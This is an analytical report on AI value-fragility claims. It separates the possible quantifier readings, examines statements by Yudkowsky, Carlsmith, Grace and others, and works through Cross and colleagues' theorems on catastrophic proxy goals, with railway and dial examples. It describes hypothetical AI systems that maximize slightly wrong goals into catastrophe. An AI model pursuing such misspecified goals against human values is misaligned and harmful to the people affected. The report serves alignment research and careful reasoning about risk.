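# Do some or almost all near-miss goals lose nearly everything? How to read and test value-fragility claims

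## What the fragility claim says and how its readings differ

Value fragility is the claim, from AI safety, that a powerful agent whose goals come close to human values without matching them exactly would produce a future worth almost nothing by human standards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, gave the idea its name in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. The idea is still in circulation. In 2025, Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that slight deviations in training can become really big ones once an AI is smarter.

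Nobody knows how to write down human values in full, so engineers train AI systems on ratings, examples and simplified descriptions. They should expect the resulting systems to differ somewhat from what they wanted. The website Reducing Suffering uses the term "near miss" for alignment that is mostly correct but slightly wrong. In this report, a near-miss goal, or small departure, is a goal that differs only slightly from human values on some stated measure of closeness. People who argue over value fragility often agree that some near-miss goals would be disastrous, but they may disagree enormously about how many.

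### Goals as functions

Researchers make the claim precise by treating a goal as a function on X, the set of all states the world could end up in. The human value function, f, gives each state a number for how good it is by human values. The agent's goal, g, gives each state a number that the agent uses to rank it. The agent's goal departs from human values wherever g differs from f.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Two trains approach a junction, and an agent controls the two switches. Humans want both trains to go straight. Turning delays a train, and if both trains turn, they collide.

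| Final state | Human value f | Agent's goal g |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with the humans about three of the four states. But a maximizer brings about the state its goal ranks highest, and here that state is the crash. Agreement about the other states doesn't help the humans, because the result depends only on where g peaks. If g peaks at state x_g, the humans receive f(x_g).

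The same fact can work in the humans' favour. Suppose another agent rates the four states 0.9, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. It disagrees with the humans about three states, and even prefers a crash to a delay. It still sends both trains straight, because it rates that state highest. Counting disagreements would make this agent look much worse than the first.

Real agents do not reach their favourite state with certainty, and Cross and colleagues represent this with a number k for optimizing power. At k = 0 the agent leaves the probabilities of the states unchanged. As k grows, probability moves towards states that score highly on g, and in the limit it is all on the highest-scoring states, as it is for a maximizer. One rule with this behaviour multiplies each state's starting probability by e raised to the power k·g(x), then rescales so that the total is 1. If the four railway states start out equally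 likely, that rule gives an expected human value of 0.5 at k = 0, about 0.26 at k = 10 and less than 0.01 at k = 50.

If a goal ranks two states equally at the top, the result depends on which one the agent reaches. Under Cross and colleagues' strict definition, a goal is catastrophic only if pursuing it without limit drives human value to its lowest possible level, whatever the starting probabilities and whatever route the optimization takes.

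### A claim with five blanks

"Small departures from human values lose everything" looks like a complete statement. It is closer to a form that someone has yet to fill in:

> Of the goals within [some distance, on some closeness measure] of human values, [quantifier] would lose [some amount] of what humans value if an agent with [some degree of power] pursued them, given [how likely each goal is to arise].

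English lets a speaker leave out the quantifier, the word that says how many (some, most, all). Linguists call a sentence such as "ticks carry Lyme disease" a generic, because it generalizes about a kind without giving a proportion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations*, people accept that sentence although only about 1% of ticks carry the disease, and reject "humans are right-handed" although more than 90% of humans are. The entry also describes experiments with made-up animals. People who learned that 50%, 30% or even 10% of a kind had some property often accepted the generic, while people who heard only the generic guessed very high shares, often 100%. A reader may therefore take "small departures lose everything" to mean that nearly all small departures do, even if the writer had only a few bad cases in mind.

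It is less clear whether the frightening content makes this worse. Earlier experiments suggested that people accept generics about rare properties more readily when the property is dangerous. In *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable*, Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues (2026) tested this on 175 students, who saw figures for two fictitious groups of aliens and then judged a generic about one of them. The ratings depended mostly on the actual share of the group with the feature. Danger raised them slightly, and only when about half the group had the feature. That counts against the idea that danger alone makes people accept a generic about a rare property, at least when they have the numbers. Readers of a fragility claim usually don't. Hermans and colleagues also did not ask what share people infer from a generic, which is the inference that would take a reader from "some" to "almost all".

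The second blank is the closeness measure, which measures how far g is from f. In the railway table, the agent's goal is close to human values by the number of disagreements (one state in four) but as far away as possible by the largest gap (0 against 1). *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research note, gives a more extreme example. Putting a minus sign in front of a description of human values changes the description by roughly one bit, but an agent that optimizes for the result produces the worst possible outcome. The note also describes the opposite case, in which values behave like a smooth bowl with a single best point and a small change in the parameters shifts that point only a little.

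Readings also differ on how much value must be lost. One person may count only futures at the very bottom of f, while another may count any future below some chosen level. The level matters a lot because a future can be disappointing without losing nearly everything. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how hard a near-ideal future is to reach, argues that even a world of abundance with no obvious catastrophe could fall dramatically short of what humanity might have achieved. That world would count as a failure if the threshold were set near the ideal, but not if it were set near worthlessness.

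The fourth blank is how hard the agent pursues its goal. It needs to be filled in because, in the railway example, the same g leaves half the maximum possible score at k = 0 and almost nothing at k = 50. The last blank is the distribution over departures, which gives the probabilities with which different near-miss goals would arise, for instance from a particular way of training an AI system. Any version of the claim about the share of near-miss goals that lose nearly everything needs this distribution, though some other versions don't.

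### Four readings

Once the other blanks are filled, the quantifier determines what the sentence means. Let N be the set of near-miss goals, as defined by the closeness measure. Let L be the set of goals in N that lose almost all value, as determined by the loss threshold and the degree of power. Let P be the distribution, so that P(L) is the probability that a near-miss goal loses almost all value. Let δ be a small number, say 0.05, that marks where a share stops being negligible.

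| Reading | In words | In symbols | What remains possible if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential | At least one near-miss goal loses almost all value | ∃ g ∈ N: g ∈ L | No near-miss goal loses almost all value |
| Sizeable-share | A share that is neither negligible nor close to 1 does | δ < P(L) < 1 − δ | Hardly any do, or nearly all do |
| Almost-all | A share close to 1 does | P(L) ≥ 1 − δ | Any share below 1 − δ, including a large majority |
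| Universal | Every near-miss goal does, without exception | ∀ g ∈ N: g ∈ L | Anything from no disasters to a single exception |

The universal reading implies the almost-all reading, because if every goal in N is disastrous, the disastrous share is 1 under any distribution. The almost-all reading implies the existential reading, because a positive share requires at least one disastrous goal. The sizeable-share reading also implies the existential reading, but it excludes the almost-all reading by definition. For example, someone who believes that 40% of near misses are fatal denies that almost all are.

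All of this assumes that N is not empty. In the railway world, if a rule allows disagreement on fewer than a quarter of the states, the only goal that qualifies is f itself. "Every near miss loses everything" would then be true only because there are no near misses, and the existential reading would be false.

None of the implications holds in reverse. Suppose there are exactly 1,000 near-miss goals, a training process is equally likely to produce each, and 3 of them lose everything. The existential reading is true. The share is 0.3%, so the almost-all reading and the sizeable-share reading with δ at 0.05 are both false. If the goals and their consequences stay the same, but each of the 3 bad goals now has a 33% chance of arising and the other 997 split the remaining 1%, P(L) rises to 0.99. The almost-all reading is then true, even though 997 of the 1,000 goals still don't lose everything.

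Ordinary descriptions of an error can also give very different results, so the problem isn't limited to weightings of goals that seem too uneven for anyone to use. Suppose the railway agent starts from the correct human values and something corrupts one entry. If the corruption raises one of the three lower-ranked states to 1.0, each with equal probability, the chance of a crash is 1 in 3. If it instead replaces the rating of any one of the four states, chosen at random, with a random number between 0 and 1, a crash requires it to hit the crash state (1 in 4) and the new rating to be above 0.9 (1 in 10), so the chance is 1 in 40. Both descriptions amount to "one entry is wrong", but with δ at 0.05, the sizeable-share reading is true under the first and false under the second.

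The almost-all reading lies between the existential and universal readings in strength, and it has no truth value until someone names a probability distribution over N. The existential reading is true exactly when some distribution would make the almost-all reading true, because one could place all the probability on a single disastrous goal. If N has any members, the universal reading is true exactly when every distribution would make the almost-all reading true, because otherwise one could place all the probability on a harmless goal. A person who says that almost all near misses are fatal "however they come about" is therefore making the universal claim, which one harmless near miss would refute. Yudkowsky does not go that far in *Value is Fragile*, where he writes that "Not every single blow will shatter all value".

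This also limits what an existence proof can show. Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic near misses exist under several measures of closeness, but they note that the probability of catastrophe would require a prior distribution over goals, which their model does not contain. Their informal account, *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, nevertheless introduces the worry that heavy optimization for modified values is "likely" to end in a valueless world. That is a claim about what share of near misses are catastrophic, which the theorems do not establish.

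*Formalizing the fragility of values* is unusually explicit in stating the sizeable-share reading. It states the belief that a "non-trivial fraction" of the approximate values that would actually end up in an AI system would be catastrophic under a plausible amount of optimization, and that another non-trivial fraction would turn out well. It specifies the distribution as whatever real development would produce and the optimization as a plausible amount, but it gives no figure for either and doesn't say how close values must be to count as "approximate".

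Here, "almost all" means that the share of near-miss goals that are disastrous is close to 1, such as 95% or 99%, and the exceptions may have a real chance of arising. Mathematicians commonly use the phrase more strictly, to mean that the exceptions have probability zero. When there are infinitely many near-miss goals, disastrous ones can also exist with a combined probability of zero, in which case the existential reading is true even though their share is zero.

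### The order in which to judge a claim

A reader who meets a fragility claim can take the blanks in roughly this order:

1. Find the quantifier. If the text has only a generic, look at what its examples and conclusions commit the writer to.
2. Fix what "small" and "lost" mean, along with how hard the agent pursues its goal. Until then nobody can say which goals belong to N or to L.
3. For a claim about a share, choose a distribution and give a reason for it, preferably one that comes from how agents actually acquire their goals. An existential or universal claim can skip this step.
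4. Look for evidence of the right kind. One disastrous near miss establishes the existential reading and one harmless near miss refutes the universal reading, but a share calls for a calculation under the chosen distribution or a sample from it.
5. Check which reading the argument for catastrophe needs. An argument that a safety test cannot exclude every disastrous goal may need only the existential reading, while an argument that disaster is the expected result needs a high share.

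## Finding the quantifier in the original texts

Yudkowsky never gives the whole argument for fragility in *Value is Fragile*. He says that it relies on about 75% of the posts he had written for the blog Overcoming Bias, that summarizing them would take more than a day, and that for now he will just deliver the conclusion. He actually delivers several conclusions, which use different quantifiers and generalize about different kinds of thing, so two people who each remember one sentence can easily end up with claims of very different strength.

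### Three general claims in one essay

He opens with the broadest claim, writing that "Any Future not shaped by a goal system with detailed reliable inheritance" from people's morals and "metamorals" (roughly, the standards by which people revise their morals) will contain almost nothing of worth. The word "any" makes this a universal claim, but it is about futures rather than goals, and it covers only futures that human values did not shape in detail. A future run by a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical agent that wants only as many paperclips as possible, clearly belongs in that group. A future run by an agent with a near-miss goal may not, because the agent could have picked up human values in detail and still have got one thing wrong.

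The opening sentence therefore covers all near misses only if a single error is enough to make the inheritance unreliable. That strict interpretation conflicts with a later passage, where Yudkowsky says that some errors would not destroy all value. It seems more natural to suppose that inheritance can survive a few mistakes, in which case the opening sentence doesn't apply to the near misses it survives. He also softens "any" within a few paragraphs, writing that if the chain of inheritance breaks, the future ends up dull and pointless "with very high probability". He doesn't say which distribution that probability comes from.

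His supporting argument also fits distant goals better than near misses. He argues that valuable things, such as art and friendship, appear only because some goal system values them and acts to create them. The conclusion that "almost nothing of worth" would remain also depends on assuming that a good future takes resources, and that agents with other purposes would use those resources for something else. This argument is reasonable for an agent with no interest in what people value, but it is much weaker for an agent that wants nearly everything people want, since that agent would work to create most of those things.

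The claim that gave the essay its title comes later. Yudkowsky writes that there is "more than one dimension of human value" whose loss, on its own, would make the future "null". He then adds a qualification: "Not every single blow will shatter all value", but more than one possible blow would. So he claims that losing any one of at least two dimensions would be fatal, but that this isn't true of every dimension. This is slightly stronger than the existential reading. If human value had 100 dimensions, he would be right whether 2 of them were fatal or 99. Near the end of the essay he warns about values "disturbed in the wrong dimension", which also suggests that only some dimensions are the wrong ones to disturb.

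His remaining general claim appears in a passage about boredom. Some people expect any intelligent mind to dislike repetition, because a mind that never tried anything new would miss better options. Yudkowsky replies that an agent only needs to explore until it has found a good enough sense of its options. After that, it gets more of what it wants by choosing the best one again and again. He concludes that "the vast majority of possible expected utility maximizers" would explore efficiently for a while and then spend most of their time repeating the best thing they had found. (An expected utility maximizer picks whichever action gives the best average result by its own goal.)

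This time the quantifier is a large majority, but of all possible maximizers, and near misses may be a tiny fraction of them. Suppose there were a million possible goals and 1,000 of them were near misses. Then 99.9% of all goals could be worthless to humans while every near miss turned out fine. The claim also depends on a distribution over maximizers, which the sentence doesn't specify. In the comments under the essay, one reader objected that Yudkowsky would need to specify an enumeration of the possible utility functions. Another thought the weighting should reflect evolution, so that an agent that drives its competitors extinct counts for far more than the agents it eliminates.

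### What three examples can establish

Yudkowsky supports the claim about fatal dimensions with three imagined minds, each of which has almost all of human value.

In the boredom example, the mind lacks only the human desire not to do the same thing over and over. It spends the rest of time replaying one highly optimized experience. In the example about external referents, the mind knows which feelings humans most enjoy but not that those feelings are supposed to be about something. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it never does any of these things. Yudkowsky says it has become its own experience machine, a reference to the philosophers' thought experiment about a device that supplies any experience a person might want. In the example about subjective experience, the agent makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody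 is there to enjoy them.

One example would establish the existential reading, but Yudkowsky says "more than one", so he needs two. An example counts only if the imagined goal is a near miss, the agent would behave as he describes, and the result would be nearly worthless by human values.

All three goals are near misses if we measure closeness by how few values they leave out of a long list. It is less clear whether the agents could exist. Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't "quite know" whether the unconscious discoverer is possible, because consciousness still confuses him. If it isn't, the other two examples are still "more than one".

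Whether these futures are worthless is harder to settle. In the essay *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that a decent number of people, including several of his friends, endorse values that would permit endless repetition of the best experiences, or lives inside an experience machine. According to those values, a universe full of repeated bliss might be wonderful. These people could change their minds after long reflection, but Carlsmith calls the expectation that people would converge this way a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

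A participant in an online discussion of "mostly friendly" AI offered a case that supports the same conclusion. A superintelligence with a hand-coded goal scans every living person and, without their noticing, moves each one into a separate simulation of their old life. They live long and excellent lives. The science they learn in the simulation is true of the real world, and they find love that lasts for centuries, though presumably with simulated partners. The participant asked whether this future would be better or worse than the destruction of all intelligence that originated on Earth. Anyone who answers "much better" has some reason to doubt that a partial loss of contact with reality is fatal to a future's value, even if Yudkowsky's pure experience machine still seems empty to them.

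So the strength of each example depends on what f, the human value function, contains. This is a small problem for the existential reading, which needs only one convincing case, but a larger one for any attempt to count the fatal dimensions, because people will disagree about entries on the list.

The examples don't show what share of near misses are fatal, because Yudkowsky chose them for going wrong. Carlsmith cites an observation by Katja Grace, who writes about the risks of AI, that they are all rather specific ways of being slightly different. In each one, the agent entirely lacks a value that matters at every moment of the future, such as consciousness. The future would presumably lose much less if the agent instead lacked the human fondness for spicy food.

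Even if someone had drawn three near-miss goals at random from an agreed distribution, and all three had proved fatal, the result would be weak evidence about the share of such goals that are fatal. If the true share were 40%, all three would still prove fatal 6.4% of the time, so the result wouldn't even rule out a share of 40% by the usual 5% standard. Ruling out a share of 95% or less by the same standard would take 59 fatal goals in a row.

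Yudkowsky has sometimes made a more general claim, one that goes beyond a few hand-picked omissions. Carlsmith quotes him on an exact, 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness that someone begins to mutate. Yudkowsky says that the value an AI would create with the mutated description "falls off rapidly". He may have a distribution in mind, such as random changes to bytes, but he doesn't say how the mutations arise or how many the decline takes. A rapid decline over several mutations is also different from a total loss after one.

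### The telephone number

Four years after the essay, Yudkowsky put the idea more memorably in *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications*, a blog post published on 5 May 2013 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research organization he founded. "Getting a goal system 90% right does not give you 90% of the value", he writes, just as dialling nine of the ten digits of his phone number correctly won't connect you to someone who is 90% similar to him.

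Taken literally, this means only that value does not rise in proportion to accuracy. It would be true if a goal system that was 90% right delivered 60% of the value, or if it delivered everything in some cases and nothing in others. But the telephone comparison suggests a much stronger claim. A ten-digit number has 90 neighbours that differ from it in one digit (ten positions, with nine wrong digits for each), and none of them reaches Yudkowsky. If values worked like telephone numbers, the universal reading would be true, and the line "Not every single blow will shatter all value" would be false.

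The comparison also assumes that human values, like telephone numbers, have no redundancy. A wrong digit in a telephone number can't be corrected from the others, but a letter with a misspelt street name usually arrives because the rest of the address shows where it should go. People disagree about whether human values are more like a telephone number or a postal address, so this assumption most needs an argument, and the comparison gives no reason to accept it.

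Yudkowsky retreats from it in the next sentence, where he says that there are "multiple dimensions" whose elimination would remove almost all value, which repeats the 2009 claim. His example is an alien species that shares almost all of human value but has a much lower setting for boredom, and that "might" devote most of its computing power to replaying one peak experience. Unlike the mind in the 2009 essay, these aliens still have some capacity for boredom. He then describes Friendly AI, his term for AI that reliably serves human values, as reaching a threshold at which the goal is good enough. Unlike a telephone number, a goal that only has to meet a threshold can contain small errors.

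He is even less worried about small differences in the part of the post on what he calls indirect normativity, which means having an AI work out what is right by studying and idealizing how humans make decisions, instead of giving it a list of good things. If two projects both did this correctly, but one had researchers who were 20% nicer and kinder, he says we could still hope for results of about equal expected value. This example compares the researchers' intentions rather than finished goals, so it isn't a near miss in the sense used here, but it does show that he didn't think every small difference at the start would ruin the outcome.

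The post also distinguishes the claims more clearly than the essay does. Yudkowsky says that a superintelligence with a randomly generated utility function would do nothing worthwhile with the galaxy, but he assigns this claim to "complexity of value", a separate thesis from fragility. The separation is useful because random goals can be worthless even if near misses are mostly harmless.

Still, "90% right" raises a fair question about the 2009 claim. A goal that is 90% right might contain many errors, and it takes only one fatal error to ruin the result. Suppose that human value has 100 equally countable dimensions, that a goal loses some of them at random, and that a goal loses nearly all value exactly when it lacks at least one fatal dimension. The chance of disaster then depends on how many dimensions are fatal:

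| Fatal dimensions out of 100 | Chance of disaster if the goal loses 1 | Chance of disaster if the goal loses 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 19% |
| 5 | 5% | 42% |
| 25 | 25% | 95% |
| 100 (the telephone picture) | 100% | 100% |

Every row except the last agrees with what Yudkowsky wrote in 2009. With 25 fatal dimensions, almost all goals that are "90% right" lose nearly everything, even though three out of four single errors are survivable. With 2 fatal dimensions, about four in five such goals avoid that loss. The real situation is surely messier, since training doesn't delete values at random and nobody knows how to count dimensions of value. But the calculation shows how someone could get from the essay's modest claim to the almost-all reading. They would need a figure for the number of fatal dimensions and a distribution over errors, and Yudkowsky gives neither.

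### How the claim changed in later restatements

The participant who imagined the simulated lives introduced the scenario by asking whether Yudkowsky was right that if we get just one piece wrong, the whole endeavour is worthless. Other readers objected that he had not said this, and one pasted in the original passage about single blows. The participant agreed, but left the question in place for educational purposes, with a note that it completely misrepresented Yudkowsky's position. The mistake is easy to make because "there is one piece whose loss ruins everything" and "the loss of any one piece ruins everything" use nearly the same words, though only the second is the universal reading.

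Some restatements are ambiguous between the two. The popular account *value is complex and fragile* warns that if we leave something out, "even something that seems trivial", then things "can go disastrously wrong". This could mean that some trivial-seeming omissions are disastrous, or that every omission, however trivial it seems, carries some risk of disaster. The account then quotes Yudkowsky's boredom example, which supports the weaker interpretation. The stronger one would need a reason to think that no omission is safe.

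Grace's 2019 version is among the strongest. She describes the fragility argument as the claim that if there is "basically any distance" between a description of what we want and what is truly good, "you will lose everything". Apart from the word "basically", that is the universal reading. She was explaining why she found the argument unconvincing, and she suspected that it rested on a few examples in which somebody's written-down values left something out altogether. One reply called her wording an oversimplification but conceded that people tend to use it in discussion, which suggests that Grace was reporting the claim as she had heard it and not inventing a weak opponent. Even so, an objection to "basically any distance" doesn't refute Yudkowsky's 2009 claim, since he had already said that some blows are harmless, or at least leave some value intact.

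Earlier in the same piece, Grace gives another summary with a different quantifier. She writes that if we get the description of a good future even slightly wrong, "most futures that fit our description will be worthless". Here "most" refers to the futures that fit one faulty description, not to faulty descriptions. The difference matters because a maximizer doesn't pick at random from the futures that fit, so the proportion that are worthless doesn't determine whether the one it picks is worthless.

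In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith applies the universal reading to humans as well as AI. If any small difference in values is fatal under heavy optimization, two utilitarians who disagree slightly about which kind of pleasure is best should each regard the other's ideal universe as worthless. Someone whose values shift a little after reading a book should dread being ruled by their later self. Carlsmith says that Yudkowsky doesn't hold this view. The argument doesn't refute the universal reading, since a believer could accept all of these consequences, but it shows how much people must believe about one another, as well as about machines, to accept that reading.

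Carlsmith (2024) gives a more cautious definition of his own in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, where value fragility is the claim that slightly different value systems "tend to lead in importantly-different directions" under extreme optimization. "Tend to" describes what usually happens, so the claim depends on which differences are usual, and he doesn't specify them. The definition covers any two value systems, human or not. It also implies less damage, because a future can go in an importantly different direction and still be worth a lot. Later in the essay, he says we should expect a future optimized for one system "by default" to be quite low in value by the other's standards, and in a further revision he says without qualification that it "will be" low.

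That last wording can't hold for every pair of value systems, and Carlsmith himself gives a counterexample. One agent wants at least one paperclip, and another wants as many as possible. A universe optimized for the second agent's goal satisfies the first agent completely. The reverse isn't true, since the first agent has no reason to make more than one paperclip.

He also summarizes Yudkowsky's original claim as saying that if we get human values even slightly wrong, all the value "might well" get lost. He thinks people often take a broader lesson from the debate about what slightly wrong values tend to do. His evidence is his impression of the debate, but it agrees with the examples above.

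*Formalizing the fragility of values* makes claims with the same range of strengths within a few paragraphs. It opens with a generic claim that if you slightly modify an accurate description of human values and optimize hard for the result, the outcome "will not be very valuable" by the original values. It then concedes that "usually small changes have small effects", and only then makes its sizeable-share claim. Someone who stopped after the opening could easily report its position as close to the universal reading.

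The 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares doesn't settle what Yudkowsky now believes about near misses. In a passage that *IABIED Book Review* quotes, they say that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". This is a very confident almost-all claim, but it covers whatever preferences training produces, including ones nothing like ours. If training nearly always misses by a wide margin, the claim is true even if every near miss is harmless. The review also lists fragility among the beliefs behind the book's pessimism, in the form that losing just a few key values could ruin the future. But it illustrates this with a quote of the 2009 example about subjective experience, which isn't evidence of a newer or stronger claim.

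The book's online supplement addresses near misses more directly. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares first write that even if people almost perfectly loaded human values into a superintelligence, the outcome "wouldn't necessarily be good". This is the existential reading, and they illustrate it with an AI that lacks only a preference for novelty. They then say that creatures "missing at least one crucial desire" would likely produce catastrophic outcomes. How much this adds depends on what "crucial" means. If a crucial desire is one whose absence would be disastrous, the sentence is nearly true by definition and does not establish how many desires are crucial.

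Later, they make a stronger claim than any in the 2009 essay. They write that caring about humans in the right way is a narrow target, and that "barely missing the target is likely" to end in catastrophe. This is a claim about the share of near misses. "Likely" suggests more than half, which would fit either a sizeable share or almost all. They don't specify a distribution. They support the claim with a list of ways an AI could care about humans a little and still get it wrong. It might grant every wish without safeguards, so that humanity dies the first time someone wishes for that. It might decide that all life forms count nearly equally as people, and build a paradise for nematodes. It might govern humanity by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.

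These are hand-picked cases, like the three in 2009, and Yudkowsky and Soares say they are examples, not predictions. They also vary widely in how much value they would lose. Human extinction loses everything, but a long future under the values of the 2020s, however stifling, would still contain friendships, music and children. It counts as a disaster only if the bar for an acceptable future is fairly high. The list makes it plausible that a rough instruction to care about people can fail in many ways, but it doesn't show that most near misses lose nearly everything.

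The supplement also contains two qualifications that summaries could easily drop. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think the AI without a preference for novelty is a plausible outcome. They say engineers skilled enough to instil everything except novelty would almost surely be skilled enough to stop the AI before it acted on an unfinished goal. They expect real failures to be much further from human values. In a footnote, they also deny that an AI's values would have to be impossibly perfect. In principle, an AI could have the goal of doing what humans mean, so nobody would have to list every human desire and give it the right weight. They think current methods are nowhere near good enough to build such an AI, but that is a claim about how well engineers can give an AI the goal they intend.

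The table lists the main statements and their quantifiers. "Not needed" marks statements that an example could prove without any distribution. Of the statements about shares or tendencies, only the one in *Formalizing the fragility of values* both applies to near misses and specifies where they would come from.

| Statement | Quantifier | What it generalizes about | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
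| *Value is Fragile*, opening sentence | Any, later "with very high probability" | Futures that human values did not shape in detail | None |
| *Value is Fragile*, on single blows | More than one, but not every one | Losses of a single dimension of value | Not needed |
| *Value is Fragile*, on repetition | The vast majority | All possible expected utility maximizers | None |
| Yudkowsky on mutated happiness, as Carlsmith quotes him | None stated; value "falls off rapidly" | Mutations of an exact description | A hint of random mutation |
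| MIRI, telephone comparison | Every, if the picture is exact | Goals with any digit wrong | Not needed |
| MIRI, next sentence | Multiple | Eliminations of a dimension of value | Not needed |
| The reader's question, later corrected | Any one | Pieces of human value | Not needed |
| *value is complex and fragile* | "Can" | Omissions, including trivial-seeming ones | Not needed |
| Grace, 2019 | "Basically any" | Gaps between a description and what is good | None |
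| Carlsmith, 2024 | "Tend to" | Pairs of slightly different value systems | None |
| *Formalizing the fragility of values* | A non-trivial fraction | Approximate values that would end up in an AI | Real AI development, without figures |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, as *IABIED Book Review* quotes it | All but a vanishing share | Preferences of a mature AI, near or far | Any training method, without figures |
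| If Anyone Builds It, online supplement | "Likely" | Narrow misses of the right kind of caring | None |

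## Deciding what makes a goal close to human values

When Yudkowsky writes about a goal system that is "90% right", he doesn't say what the 90% is a percentage of. It could be the share of situations that the agent rates as humans would, the share of human values that made it into the goal, or the share of a written description that someone copied correctly. The choice matters because the measure of closeness can by itself determine whether any near-miss goals lose nearly everything.

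### The largest gap

One strict measure is the largest gap, which is the biggest difference between f and g at any state. Suppose the largest gap is no more than e. Let x_f be the state that humans rank highest and x_g the state that the agent ranks highest. Then:

> f(x_g) ≥ g(x_g) − e ≥ g(x_f) − e ≥ f(x_f) − 2e

The outer two steps hold because f and g never differ by more than e, and the middle step holds because x_g maximizes g. So the humans lose at most 2e when an agent maximizes g.

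The loss comes close to 2e when the agent underrates the best state and overrates a worse one by the same amount. In the railway example, humans rate sending both trains straight at 0.9 and delaying train 2 at 0.7. An agent that rates these states at 0.79 and 0.81 will delay the train, so two errors of 0.11 lead to a loss of 0.2. But errors of this size can't cause a crash. Humans rate a crash at 0.0, so an agent can't rank it at the top unless the largest gap is at least 0.45.

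If f runs from 0 to 1, a goal must differ from f by at least 0.475 somewhere to leave humans with 5% or less of the best outcome. Few people would call an error of nearly half the scale small. Under this measure, no near-miss goal loses almost everything, so the existential reading is false, and so are the stronger readings.

This result needs a few qualifications. Whether an error is small depends on what is at stake. If the agent can reach only futures that humans rate between 0 and 0.1, a gap of 0.05 can be enough to lose all the available value. The two functions also need a common scale, because an agent that doubled every human rating would make the same choices as humans despite the large gaps. And if the goal scores each moment instead of the whole future, the losses add up. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, gives the bound in that case as 2e per time step. With e at 0.01,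 an agent could lose up to 20 of a possible 1,000 points over 1,000 steps.

An agent with a big largest gap can also get a good result, although the bound guarantees one only when that gap is small. The agent in the first section rated the four railway states 0.9, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. Its largest gap is 0.6, yet it still sends both trains straight.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, uses the 2e bound to argue that proxies (measurable stand-ins for what people want) go wrong because they generalize badly, not because they are slightly inaccurate. One of his examples is the story of British officials who paid a reward for dead snakes, which led people to farm them. While people were catching wild snakes, the number of dead ones was a reasonable guide to what the officials wanted. Once there were snake farms, it wasn't even approximately right. If the largest gap between the ratings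 is small, this kind of failure is ruled out, but only because the ratings then have to be close in every possible situation, including those that nobody has created yet.

### The disagreement rate

A more modest measure is the disagreement rate, the share of states to which f and g assign different values. Cross and colleagues imagine researchers whose training process guarantees that this rate is at most β. They call this guarantee a proxy condition, and any goal that satisfies it a proxy for f. The researchers release an agent with such a goal to optimize the world. In the simplest version, the world has a finite number of states, every state counts equally, and both functions use the same scale from 0 to 1.

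The paper's Theorem 4.1 covers worlds where humans rate no state at a perfect 1 and don't rate all states the same. In these worlds, a catastrophic proxy exists exactly when β is at least 1/|X|, where |X| is the number of states. If β is below 1/|X|, a single disagreement breaks the condition, so only f itself passes. If β is 1/|X| or more, one can copy f and change the worst state's rating to 1. The copy disagrees with f only about that state, which is now the agent's favourite.

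The railway agent that crashes the trains is an example of this construction. The railway has four states, so the theorem's threshold is 1/4, and the agent is wrong only about the crash. Each extra switch doubles the number of states. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 states, so the researchers could exclude every catastrophic goal only by guaranteeing a disagreement rate below 1 in 1,048,576, which would mean no errors at all.

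Theorem 4.2 gives a more hopeful result for worlds where humans may rate some states as perfect, as long as f takes at least three different values. In these worlds, a catastrophic proxy exists exactly when β is at least (the number of perfect states + 1)/|X|. The table shows why, using a version of the railway in which humans rate "both trains go straight" at 1.0 instead of 0.9.

| Final state | Human value f | Goal with one error | Goal with two errors |
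|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With one error, the agent rates the crash as highly as the perfect outcome. It might bring about either, so the goal isn't catastrophic in the strict sense. With two errors, the agent rates the crash above every other state. To be catastrophic, a goal must misrate every perfect state and overrate the worst one. In a world with 1,000 states, 300 of them perfect, that takes at least 301 errors, or a disagreement rate of 30.1%.

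Cross and colleagues conclude that people can tolerate more misspecification if there are more outcomes they would be completely happy with. That seems right, but the guarantee is weaker than it looks. It depends on a scale that stops at 1, so that the agent can't rate a crash above a perfect outcome. The goal with one error also counts as acceptable under the guarantee, although an agent that tossed a coin to choose between the two states it rates highest would crash the trains half the time.

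Both theorems are existence results, and the probability of a disaster can shrink even as the condition becomes harder to meet. In the earlier example where an error gives one randomly chosen state a random rating, the chance of a crash was 1 in 40. With 20 switches and the same best rating, the chance that the agent prefers the worst state is about 1 in 10 million. Other terrible states may exist and would raise the chance of a terrible result, but the theorems don't count them.

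### The thin spike

Most real quantities, such as positions and temperatures, vary continuously. To model these, Cross and colleagues let a state be any list of n numbers between 0 and 1. They require f and g to be continuous and to reach both 0 and 1 somewhere. They also relax the proxy condition so that differences of up to a tolerance α don't count. A goal qualifies if, at a state drawn from some sampling distribution, the probability that it differs from f by more than α is below β.

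According to their Theorem 5.1, a catastrophic goal satisfies this condition for every f, however small α and β are. They prove it by building one. Suppose the world is a single dial with positions from 0 to 1, and that humans want it turned up as far as possible, so f(x) = x. Let α be 0.1, let β be 0.01, and let the researchers sample all positions equally. The construction then goes like this:

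1. Copy f, but raise every rating below 0.05 to 0.05 and lower every rating above 0.95 to 0.95. No rating changes by more than 0.05, which is within the tolerance.
2. Find the worst state, which is position 0. Add a spike there that climbs to 1 over a stretch of 0.003.
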